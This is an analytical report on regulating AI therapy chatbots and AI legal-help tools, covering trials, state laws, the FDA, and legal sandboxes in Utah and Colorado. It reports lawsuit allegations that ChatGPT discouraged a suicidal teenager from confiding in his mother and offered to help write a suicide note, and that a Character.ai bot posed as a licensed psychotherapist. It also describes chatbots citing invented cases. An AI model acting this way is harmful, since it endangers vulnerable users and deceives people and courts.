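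Another group simulated longer conversations between popular character chatbots and software playing emotionally vulnerable users. The simulated user's mental state became measurably worse in 34.4% of these conversations, according to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. The figure is useful for finding dangerous patterns, but it cannot predict how many people would deteriorate because no real users were involved.

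Newer models should do better on tests like these. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its latest version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the test and the standard. The conversations were deliberately hard, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, but with hundreds of millions of users, many hard conversations will still occur.

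OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures show how often people in crisis turn to ChatGPT, but not whether it caused the crisis or what happened next. ChatGPT may have talked some of these users out of suicide and pushed others towards it, and counting conversations cannot distinguish these outcomes.

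### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a dangerous discussion. If so, counting helpline referrals would be a poor way to check whether a service is safe.

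In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.ai over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on Character.ai's chatbots and that one had presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

In these cases, teenagers used a general-purpose chatbot and a companion service without a clinician monitoring them. The trials of Therabot, Kai and Limbic Care enrolled adults. Limbic's trial also excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Kai's excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. A low rate of harm in such trials is therefore weak evidence about the risk to the people most likely to be harmed. Deaths linked to ChatGPT also do not show that a supervised tool for adults with mild depression is dangerous.

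### Who is using them?

Some chatbot users, like Johansson, have no care, and some, like Rottenberg, already have a therapist. Others would have looked for a therapist if they had not had a chatbot.

Surveys are much better at measuring how many people use chatbots for support than which of these groups they belong to. KFF found that 16% of American adults had done so in a year, but that figure combines all three groups. In a national survey from early 2025, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice, rising to 22% of those aged 18 to 21. More than nine in ten of these users said the advice was helpful. But the survey did not establish how many had a diagnosed illness, and a student who was lonely could have given the same answer as one who was suicidal.

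In the 2026 Kai trial, students with high levels of loneliness used the chatbot about twice as much as the least lonely, and lonelier students also gained more. That is encouraging if they had nobody to talk to. But Eisikovits fears that chatbots could make lonely people less inclined to look for company, and better symptom scores after 12 weeks don't show whether that happened.

The trials provide almost no evidence on whether chatbots replace therapists. The Limbic and Kai trials excluded people who were in therapy, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone under psychiatric treatment. This makes the participants more like people without care, so the results are more relevant where therapists are scarce, but it leaves out anyone who might drop a therapist for an app. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level problems do not seek professional help. A chatbot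 may lead some of them to see a therapist and discourage others from ever seeing one.

Researchers could test whether chatbots affect people's use of therapy by counting how many people in each group of a trial later start or stop it. The maternal health trial made a similar comparison of emergency visits and postnatal check-ups and found no significant difference in either. A therapy trial would need to recruit people who can get a therapist as well as people who cannot, and follow them for longer than the usual few weeks.

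## Should AI therapy be banned, approved or conditionally permitted?

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states that had banned AI therapy by November 2026. Legislators did not wait for trials to show whether chatbots can replace therapists. The laws differ widely. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont forbid companies to offer AI therapy without a professional. Nevada forbids AI systems built to provide therapy. Colorado and Tennessee mainly restrict what companies may claim about their products.

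### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The ban applies regardless of whether the service works or whether the client could have found a therapist.

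The Act also limits what therapists may do with AI. They may not let it:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own
- communicate with clients therapeutically
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. A therapist therefore probably cannot give a client a chatbot to use between sessions, even if the therapist reads every message. The Act has no exception for research either, so a trial like Therabot's would be hard to run in Illinois.

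Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and routine letters. They may also use it to write up their notes, analyse anonymised data and find services to refer clients to, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. Before the software records or transcribes a session, the client must be told in writing what it is for and agree to its use. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

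After a hearing, the state's licensing department can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm done. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It does not exempt FDA-authorised products, so, as Aldhalimi points out, it treats vetted and unvetted medical devices alike. Its definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians. Aldhalimi concludes that a psychologist could be penalised for using an AI tool that a psychiatrist could use freely with the same patient.

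The self-help exemption makes a company's choice of words very important. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes Earkick, an app whose chatbot looks like a panda. The company at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, then adopted the word because users were searching for it. In September 2025 it changed the description on its website from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". Earkick has stayed available in Illinois, and its chief executive calls the law "very muddy". A regulator might still decide that the chatbot offers therapy, but if the new description is enough, the company has complied without making the chatbot any safer.

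### How far the other six laws go

In 2026, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont passed bans much like Illinois's, but all three made exceptions for products with some supporting evidence. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets a company offer AI therapy in a study that an ethics board has approved. A professional may also recommend an FDA-authorised product, or use other AI tools that meet federal privacy rules, provided they review and approve the service. Maine exempts approved research and tools authorised by federal health agencies, according to the law firm Orrick.

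The amended bill for the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) exempts research and FDA-cleared tools. It also appears to allow AI to have therapeutic conversations with a client if a professional is already treating the client and oversees the use. Under another clause, therapists may discuss a chatbot that a client has chosen to use, and should explain its risks and step in if the client is in danger. This is a sensible response to cases like Rottenberg's, but it helps only if the client mentions the chatbot. The bill sets penalties for breaches of confidentiality but none for offering AI therapy. Orrick's *Rhode Island* suggests that offering it could instead lead to a court order or the loss of a licence.

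The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not suggest that their AI can provide such care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative work, and public schools may not use it in place of a counsellor. ChatGPT was not programmed specifically for therapy, so OpenAI may still offer it as long as the company doesn't present it as a source of professional care.

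The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* does not stop companies from offering a chatbot to people in distress. It does forbid them to claim that their AI provides psychotherapy, is equivalent to a licensed therapist, or offers the confidentiality a therapist would. Professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with a client unless the professional, the client and the AI are all interacting in real time. The law is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest. One of its sponsors, Gretchen Rydin, said it requires a licensed human to provide all psychotherapy, as quoted by Digital Health Insights. The bill as introduced did contain a general ban on offering psychotherapy without a regulated professional, but the final text does not.

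Colorado also exempts FDA-authorised products, but only if they do not diagnose or treat a mental disorder. This is puzzling, because an app that the FDA has cleared to treat depression would seem not to qualify for the exemption.

Tennessee's law is a single sentence about advertising, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by the maker of a wellness app.

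| State | In force | What companies may not do | Exception for research or tested tools | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offer AI therapy without a licensed professional | None | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Offer AI built for mental health care, or claim that AI can provide it | None | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Maine | July 2026 | Offer AI therapy without a licensed professional | Approved research and federally authorised tools | Action for unfair trade practices |
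| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Offer AI therapy without a licensed professional | Approved research and FDA-cleared tools | None stated for AI therapy |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Offer AI mental health services without a professional | Approved studies, and FDA-authorised tools that a professional recommends | Lawsuits by the state or by individuals |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or equals a licensed therapist | Research, and some FDA-authorised tools | Up to $20,000 per deceptive practice |
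| Tennessee | July 2026 | Claim that AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | None | $5,000 per violation |

The total of seven is somewhat arbitrary. Nebraska's new law bars chatbots from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. The law is similar to Tennessee's, but Nebraska is not on Ruder's list.

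California nearly joined them when its legislature passed SB 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and added rules for AI in formal health care (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*). The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. According to Moen, the bill was vetoed.

### The case for a ban

Mario Treto Jr., who runs the Illinois licensing department, told Shastri that therapy is "more than just word exchanges" and requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility. He does not think AI can truly replicate any of these yet.

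Treto may be right about all three, but the argument compares a chatbot with a good therapist and does not show that someone without a therapist is better off with no chatbot. The word "yet" implies that the position could change, but the Illinois Act has no end date and gives a developer no way to show that the position has changed. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, made this complaint to Shastri. Jacobson thinks the field should move much more cautiously, but also that the traditional system "is really failing folks".

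Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, responds to the scarcity argument by saying that many people who feel sad do not need a therapist, and that those with serious illness or suicidal thoughts need something better than a bot. This is a good reason to keep chatbots away from people in immediate danger, but a weaker reason to deny them to someone with moderate depression and no prospect of treatment, who falls between Hillman's two groups.

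Social workers also have a financial interest in restricting therapy to licensed people. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, says that AI platforms threatened both public safety and the integrity of licensed professionals. One policy can address both concerns, but legislators should be wary when their main source of advice is the profession that would lose clients.

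A better argument for a ban is that users cannot easily tell a tested product from an untested one. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that a chatbot grounded in science, built with experts and monitored by people could help users before they reach a crisis. But she said no such product was on the commercial market in autumn 2025. If that was right, Illinois gave up little by banning what was on sale. A state with a ban gives up more as products improve, and it will find this hard to notice if it has no route for testing them.

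Bans on misleading claims deal with part of this problem and have much smaller drawbacks. Someone who believes that an app is a therapist may assume that it keeps confidences, has training and will act in an emergency. Colorado and Tennessee forbid companies to encourage such beliefs, but people who have nothing else can keep using the app. These laws do not make a dangerous chatbot safer, though, and people may trust a fluent chatbot whatever its label.

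### Ash left Illinois, but ChatGPT stayed

After the Illinois law passed, Slingshot AI blocked new users in the state from Ash, its purpose-built therapy app. People who downloaded the app saw a message urging them to email their legislators. The message said that "misguided legislation" had shut out tools like Ash, while the chatbots lawmakers had meant to control were still unregulated.

The company was defending its own business, but it had a point about the law. ChatGPT does not advertise itself as therapy, so the Illinois ban on offering therapy does not clearly cover it, even if users ask it for therapy. Earkick and Ash responded to the law in opposite ways. An app that openly offers therapy has to leave Illinois, but it may be able to stay if it calls itself something else.

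Whether this made anyone less safe depends on what Ash's users did next. They could have opened ChatGPT, found a therapist, called a friend or done nothing. Stanford HAI warned of a shift to general-purpose chatbots, but neither it nor the message from Ash gives figures to support this. The shift is plausible, because ChatGPT is free and many people already have it on their phones, but these sources don't show that it happened.

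AI companies could help settle the question. OpenAI already estimates how many of its users show signs of a crisis. It could also compare how the number of conversations about mental health changed in Illinois after August 2025 with how it changed in a neighbouring state that had no ban. Stanford HAI notes that companies hold most of this kind of data and that there is no good arrangement for sharing it with researchers or regulators.

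Even if most of Ash's users switched to ChatGPT, they may not have lost much, because the small trial of ChatMind found no clear difference between that therapy app and ChatGPT. If the same is true of Ash, the ban did little harm to those who switched, but it did not protect them from chatbots either.

Other laws are starting to cover the chatbots that the therapy bans miss. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws generally require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI, protect minors and have a plan for users in crisis. They differ in which products they cover, and companies are trying to influence that coverage. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot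 laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms want safety rules written so that some of their key products are exempt.

### Utah's safe harbor

Utah chose to regulate mental health chatbots rather than ban them. Zachary Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, and the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy explain why in Huntsman Mental Health Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*. Half of Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals, and people were already using chatbots. The state did not want to drive them from specialised tools to riskier general ones. In its review, the state also consulted people with mental illness, who tended to stress access and independence, while clinicians stressed harm and professional risk.

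Some duties in the 2025 law, HB 452, apply to every company that supplies a mental health chatbot. Each company must tell users that they are talking to AI before they start, whenever they ask, and when they return after more than a week. It may not sell users' health information or use what they type to target advertisements at them. Each violation can cost up to $2,500.

The safe harbor is optional. It takes the form of an affirmative defence, which means that a company accused of breaking the law can escape liability by proving that it took certain precautions. The company must have filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy has to explain how the company:

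1. involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
2. tests it before release, and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist;
3. lets users report harmful conversations;
4. responds immediately when someone may be in physical danger;
5. arranges regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and effectiveness;
6. puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit.

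The company must also keep records of the models it uses, the data it trained them on and how it handles users' information.

Utah's testing requirement is surprisingly strict for a policy the state defends by pointing to people who have no therapist. A company must show that its chatbot is as safe as a human therapist. The comparison covers only risk, so a chatbot could qualify while helping much less than a therapist would. It is also unclear how a company could prove equal safety, because nobody has good figures for how often ordinary therapy does harm.

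In practice, much depends on the company's own account of clinical involvement. Aldhalimi points out that the law does not define meaningful involvement by therapists, so a developer could meet the requirement with very little. A company that does not want the defence does not have to describe any clinical involvement. Because the maximum fine is $2,500, a large company has only a modest reason to seek the defence, unless it also fears other lawsuits that the defence would cover.

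The safe harbor is also a poor way to learn whether chatbots help. It requires reviews of effectiveness, but no control group and no deadline for showing a benefit. A company could therefore keep its protection under HB 452 for years with a safe chatbot that does nothing for depression. Utah requires more of Doctronic, which must report to the state monthly and whose permission expires.

### Where the FDA stands

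A developer can also ask the FDA to authorise its chatbot as a medical device. The agency has cleared some older kinds of mental health software. In 2024, for example, it cleared Rejoyn, a six-week programme of exercises and short lessons for adults already taking antidepressants. Rejoyn requires a prescription, so it fits Palmer and Schwan's complaint that the best-tested apps go to people who already have a clinician.

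By November 2025 the FDA had not authorised any mental health device that used generative AI. That month it asked a committee of outside advisers how to assess such devices. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression in adults, at first on prescription and later without one. The agency was still working out what evidence to ask for, so even a careful developer could not be sure what would be enough.

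Approval also suits products that stay the same. Stanford HAI warns that the models behind general-purpose chatbots change so fast that safety findings soon go out of date. The FDA can approve a plan for certain changes in advance. This should help a company that controls its own model, but it would help less if an app relied on another company's model and that company replaced it.

Complying with regulation can cost too much for a small firm. Woebot Health, which made one of the best-known mental health chatbots, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

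Aldhalimi wants a federal minimum standard that has stricter rules for riskier uses and that states could add to. In December 2025, however, the White House issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal priorities. Aldhalimi thinks the laws in Utah, New York and Nevada could be among its targets.

### Paying for apps while the evidence comes in

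Germany's scheme comes closer to conditional permission. Since 2020, its medical device regulator has kept a list of health apps that public insurers must pay for. To be listed, an app must meet standards for safety, data protection and quality. The listing is permanent if the app's maker already has good evidence of a benefit. Otherwise, the maker can apply for a provisional listing with early data and a plan for a proper study. The maker then normally has 12 months to prove the benefit, and can get up to 12 more. If the maker can't prove it, the app is removed from the list.

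The study must compare people who use the app with people who do not. The comparison group can receive ordinary treatment or no treatment, depending on what such patients actually get. This is a better rule for choosing the comparison group than any in the American state laws. An app for people on a waiting list can be tested against waiting, while an app for people who already see a therapist must be tested against therapy without the app.

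By the end of 2024 Germany had listed 68 apps, and only 12 of them had proved a benefit when they joined, according to the association of public insurers. Many of the other 56 later earned a permanent place, but some did not. M-sense, a migraine app, left the list in 2022 after its study failed to show the required benefit. A deadline can therefore remove a product that does not work, which Utah's safe harbor cannot do.

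Insurers object that they pay for unproven apps in the meantime, at a price the maker sets for the first year. The expense is real, but the payments give companies a reason to run the study, which American companies that supplied drugs under expanded access did not have. The risk to patients is also limited, because most of the listed apps lead users through fixed exercises and cannot invent replies as ChatGPT can.

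England's scheme is more cautious. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, can recommend a promising product for use while its maker collects more evidence. In 2023 it did this for several digital therapies for depression and anxiety. Those for depression were Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression, all structured programmes based on CBT. A trained clinician must assess each patient first, and staff support patients while they use the programme. Deprexis is also on Germany's permanent list because it had already done well in trials.

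The German and English schemes decide which apps the health system will pay for or offer, not whether a company may sell an app to the public, so free general-purpose chatbots can still compete with those apps. Both schemes also require some contact with a professional. A German patient can ask an insurer for an app without a prescription, but needs proof of a diagnosis. In England, people can refer themselves to the NHS's talking therapy service, but must still wait for someone to assess them.

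## Should AI be allowed to give legal help to people without lawyers?

States that wanted to stop AI therapy had to pass new laws, but every state already restricts the *unauthorized practice of law*, which means giving legal advice or representation without a licence. A chatbot that tells a tenant how to answer an eviction notice may well be practising law without a licence. Most states treat this as both a civil and a criminal offence, and in New York it can lead to up to four years in jail, according to the Institute for Justice's *Upsolve v. Letitia James*. Prosecutions are rare, and regulators have generally not acted against the makers of large language models, but a small company that openly offers legal help cannot count on the same treatment.

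### Where does information end and advice begin?

Anyone may publish general information about the law, but the ban covers applying the law to a particular person's situation. In Colorado, people without a licence generally may not interpret the law for someone else's case, or choose or draft a legal document for them, according to Colorado Legal Regulation's *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law (“UPL”) Issues* (2026).

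The line between legal information and legal advice is easy to cross. A website may explain that a debt claim fails if the creditor waited too long to sue. If the site asks a visitor when he last made a payment and tells him that the time limit has passed in his case, it is probably giving legal advice. ChatGPT does something like this whenever a user describes a dispute. So does tax software, which applies the law to a customer's figures and fills in a return. A draft report in *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), from the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, notes that such software would break the rules in some places, yet nobody proposes to shut it down.

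A tool is also more useful when it applies the law to someone's facts. Bednarz and colleagues describe a tool that the Los Angeles Superior Court built for people with traffic tickets, which at first explained the options only in general terms. When the court redesigned it to look up each person's ticket and show the options for that case, use more than tripled. A company that limits its tool to general information to avoid legal risk may therefore find that few people want it.

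Many companies say they provide information and not advice, but this doesn't change what their software does. Mistakes in advice about a person's own case do more harm than mistakes in a general guide, because people are more likely to act on the advice. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the distinction between information and advice no longer makes sense. Even so, the distinction is a poor guide to which tools a state should forbid.

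### Whom does the ban protect?

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2022 17* (2022) gives several purposes for the ban. The ban is meant to ensure that people who help others with legal matters are competent enough not to damage their clients' liberty or property, and to keep courts from wasting time on the work of unqualified helpers. The court also wants people to have access to justice at a reasonable cost, which it says means letting nonlawyers do limited legal work in some circumstances.

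Colorado already allows nonlawyers to do a good deal of legal work. Real estate brokers may fill in approved forms for their customers' sales. Nonlawyers may represent workers at unemployment hearings, and federal rules let them appear before many agencies, including the Social Security Administration. Since 2024 the state has licensed paraprofessionals to handle some family cases without a lawyer's supervision, an idea that Washington State tried earlier with its legal technicians. The ban on legal work by nonlawyers has always had exceptions, but somebody has to authorise each one, and nobody has yet done so for most AI tools.

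Critics say that the ban also shields lawyers from competition. Bednarz and colleagues cite research by Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone on American automobile clubs, which handled tens of thousands of legal claims a year for their members until bar associations forced them to stop during the Depression. Engstrom and Stone found no documented evidence that the clubs had harmed their members. Enforcement of the ban today often begins with a complaint from a lawyer rather than a customer.

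The history makes the charge plausible, but neither fact proves it. Few people were recording harm to auto club members in the 1930s. Lawyers are also better able than customers to notice that a will is invalid or a defence is missing, so their complaints can be both self-interested and correct. The stronger objection is that enforcing a ban in this way ignores people who found no help at all.

### A pastor, a one-page form and the First Amendment

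When a company sues a consumer over a debt and the consumer does not respond, the court usually enters a default judgment, ruling for the company without examining the claim. Kaplan's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (2026) cites 2009 estimates by lawyers, judges and consumer advocates that consumers lose between 60% and 95% of debt cases this way. Some never learn of the lawsuit. Others have a good defence, such as having already paid, but don't know how to raise it.

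New York publishes a one-page form on which people can answer a debt claim by ticking boxes. Some of the defences are plain, such as "It is not my debt", but others are obscure, such as "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay.

Upsolve, a nonprofit group, wanted to train people who are not lawyers, including a pastor, the Reverend John Udo-Okon, to help with this form for free. The plan resembled the task-shifting programmes in which nurses prescribed HIV drugs. Volunteers, called Justice Advocates, would train online and then follow a 12-page guide that lists the questions to ask about each box. They could help only people sued in one type of court who either had not yet answered or wanted to amend their answer. Everyone else would get a list of legal services. Upsolve would record each case and follow up with clients to check that the advice had matched the guide.

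This would still have been individual legal advice, so in January 2022 Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James. They argued that the ban, applied to their programme, violated the right to free speech. The case then went through several stages:

1. In 2022, Judge Paul Crotty ordered the state not to enforce the ban against the programme while the case continued. He held that the ban restricted speech because of its content, which the state can rarely justify.
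2. In September 2025, a federal appeals court cancelled that order. It agreed that the ban restricted speech, but not because of its content, so the state had to meet only a more lenient test. The rule must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.
3. On 5 March 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan applied this test and dismissed the case.
4. On 30 March, the US Supreme Court declined to review the 2025 decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026).

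Upsolve has appealed the dismissal. The case was back before the appeals court in June, when a libertarian research group filed Berry and Greenberg's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal* (2026).

Kaplan relied heavily on an earlier ruling that New York may require a licence for mental health counselling. He reasoned that the state has the same kind of interest in keeping out incompetent or dishonest legal advisers, and that the ban leaves people free to speak about the law in general. Upsolve could post its whole guide online, including its advice about when to tick each box, but it couldn't apply the guide to a particular person's case.

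If Upsolve published its guide, a debtor could paste it into ChatGPT, describe the lawsuit, ask which boxes to tick and get an answer much like the pastor's. Kaplan's ruling does not address AI or settle whether ChatGPT's maker would be breaking the law.

Upsolve's programme operated for years under Crotty's order, and Wimer (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, calls it successful. However, the institute represents Upsolve, and no trial tested the claim. Kaplan held that evidence could not change the outcome, because requiring a law degree, examinations and good character is reasonable enough to fall within the state's discretion. The Institute for Justice (2026) objects that under this reasoning nobody could prove that a licensing law restricts too much speech.

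The ruling is about what the Constitution allows New York to do, and the state's legislature could still permit Upsolve's programme. Kaplan accepted that the state could require something less than full qualification as a lawyer, and noted that it already lets law students work under a legal aid group's supervision after two semesters.

### How legal mistakes differ from medical ones

Unlike a doctor's mistake, which rarely benefits anyone, a mistake in a lawsuit helps the other side, which usually has no duty to point it out. If a debtor forgets to say that the time limit for suing has passed, the collector's lawyer can keep quiet. As the Colorado figures showed, people sued in county courts mostly have no lawyer, while the companies and individuals suing them usually do.

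Many legal mistakes are also final. A patient who gets poor advice about blood pressure can often change treatment the following month, but a defendant who misses a deadline may lose the case, and one who leaves a defence out of the first answer may never be able to raise it. Upsolve's volunteers would not have advised anyone who already had a default judgment, because the one-page form doesn't help at that stage.

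However, doing nothing can be just as final. An imperfect answer can do little further harm to someone who would otherwise lose by default, so even a mediocre tool is probably better than no help. Debt cases are therefore the strongest example for the scarcity argument in law. The argument is much weaker when a legal aid office would have taken the case, or when a bad step could do more harm than inaction, as when a parent agrees to give up custody.

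What people tell a legal chatbot can also be used against them. Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, and the other side can't demand to see them. In 2026 a federal court in New York held that this protection does not cover conversations with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer. Other courts have protected some AI chats under a separate rule for material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Utah's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform finds no dominant rule so far. A debtor who admits to a chatbot that they owe the money therefore can't be sure that the collector won't see it.

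Finally, a lawsuit always involves other people, whereas a patient's use of a chatbot mostly affects the patient. Judges have to read what litigants file, and opponents may have to pay a lawyer to answer it. The earlier formula for the average gain per user leaves out these burdens. Bednarz and colleagues say that courts report a marked increase in the number and length of filings from people without lawyers, much of it driven by general-purpose chatbots. Some filings cite cases that do not exist. When a man's brief did this in a Colorado appeal, the court did not punish him, but it refused to let him submit a corrected version and warned that it might penalise anyone who cited invented cases in future.

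Some extra filings are desirable. Reformers want fewer people to lose by default, and that requires more people to file answers. But the burden of extra filings is a good reason to care about quality as well as access, since a filing that cites an invented case wastes the time of a judge and an opponent who never chose to use the software.

Law also differs from medicine in that the state creates much of the difficulty. Legislatures can reduce it by simplifying court forms or dropping terms such as "laches". Bednarz and colleagues suggest requiring companies that bring debt and eviction cases to disclose key information when they file. They think this could help people without lawyers more directly than any tool.

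### How good is AI legal help?

There are few good measurements of how often legal AI tools make errors, and the best-known ones are old. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues, whose study is cited by the National Center for State Courts, tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their answers, between 17% and 33% of the time. Current products probably do better, because today's models are far stronger. But the study covered tools for lawyers, who can check a citation, which a tenant usually can't do.

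The Los Angeles court also tried a chatbot for family law. It had no access to the facts of a person's case, and its answers were accurate only 60% of the time, so the court did not release it. The court could measure the error rate before anyone relied on the answers, which most users cannot do. According to the National Center for State Courts, few legal AI tools have been rigorously studied, and a disappointing number have launched with little evidence of testing.

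An error rate is also an incomplete measure, because people may leave out facts that the model needs, as in the Oxford-led study of medical questions. A debtor, for example, may not realise that the date of the last payment matters. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers would need to follow people's cases. They could offer it to a random half of the people whom a court's help desk cannot serve, then use court records to compare how many in each half filed an answer, lost by default or had to pay. Bednarz and colleagues, who want regulators to allow these tools, concede that evidence on what happens to users is still limited.

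DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, took action against the company for failing to live up to that claim. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000, stop making such claims without evidence, and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

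Ordinary consumer law was enough to deal with false advertising, as it is in the states that restrict only what companies say about AI therapy, so the FTC did not need the ban on unauthorized practice. But it worked slowly, and a notice in 2025 could not help a subscriber who had lost a case in 2022. The FTC also did not establish how often the product's legal work was wrong. A law firm's separate lawsuit against DoNotPay failed for lack of standing, because the firm could not show the kind of injury that would let it sue.

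### Utah's legal sandbox

Utah let new legal services operate and counted complaints to try to find out whether they harm people. In August 2020 its Supreme Court issued Standing Order No. 15, which created a regulatory sandbox for law. Approved providers could use nonlawyers or software to give legal help, and nonlawyers could own the business, which the usual rules forbid. This sandbox is separate from the state commerce department's, which covers Doctronic.

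The court's regulators looked for three kinds of harm: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise a legal right, and the purchase of an unnecessary service. By January 2024, providers had delivered 76,216 services and customers had made nine complaints of such harm, or one per 8,468 services. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that three audits of providers' work also found no substantial harm.

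These results are reassuring about the sandbox but don't help much in judging AI. Lawyers, or software and staff working with them, delivered about 80% of the services. The court approved only one provider that planned to work with little or no involvement from lawyers, and it never opened. Even the lawyers' work was mostly not for tenants facing eviction, since the most common services in January 2024 were for businesses, followed by immigration and military matters. Housing had dropped off the list of leading areas in 2022.

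Complaints are also a weak measure of harm, because a customer who never learns that she had a good defence has no reason to complain. Nobody knows what proportion of harmed customers complain. If it were one in a hundred, for illustration, the true rate of harm would be about one in 85. There is also no comparable figure for ordinary law firms, so one in 8,468 could be better or worse than what people get from a lawyer.

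In March 2023 the court narrowed the sandbox to services aimed at people who lack access to legal help, and the office that ran it stopped accepting applications. In September 2024 the court told the office to resume its work and to recommend what should happen to existing providers that did not meet the new requirement. The requirement brought the sandbox closer to its purpose, and it resembles the rule that expanded access is only for patients with no satisfactory treatment. But Cornett and colleagues found that repeated changes had confused providers, and some of the sandbox's leaders thought the changes were rushed. Providers also did not know whether they could continue after the pilot ends in 2027.

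The Utah committee concludes in its draft that the sandbox came too early. It opened more than two years before ChatGPT, and when capable AI arrived, companies offered it directly to the public without asking for approval. The sandbox also had only two full-time staff and a volunteer board, with no technology experts. The state's AI office, which oversees Doctronic, has five staff and had only three companies to supervise when the committee wrote its draft. A sandbox can produce better information than a complaints line, but it needs enough people to collect and study the data, and companies need a reason to join.

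### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

Colorado chose a cheaper approach. In September 2025 the office that regulates its lawyers published a policy on when it will not take action against technology companies for practising law. Companies do not have to apply. The policy covers any provider that meets its conditions, which Bednarz and colleagues set out in detail:

- A lawyer must supervise the service or oversee its compliance.
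- The provider must tell users that it is not a lawyer or a law firm, explain how it handles their information, and get them to acknowledge both.
- It may not claim to represent anyone, promise a result or say that its service equals a lawyer's.
- It must give refunds in circumstances where a lawyer would have to.
- It may not harm users through gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct, or disrupt the work of the courts.

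The policy excludes any case that could lead to imprisonment or juvenile detention, affect a child's safety, or end someone's custody or parental rights. Some members of the drafting group opposed these exclusions because so many people in such cases have no lawyer. But mistakes can also do the most damage in these cases, so it is sensible to wait for better evidence before including them.

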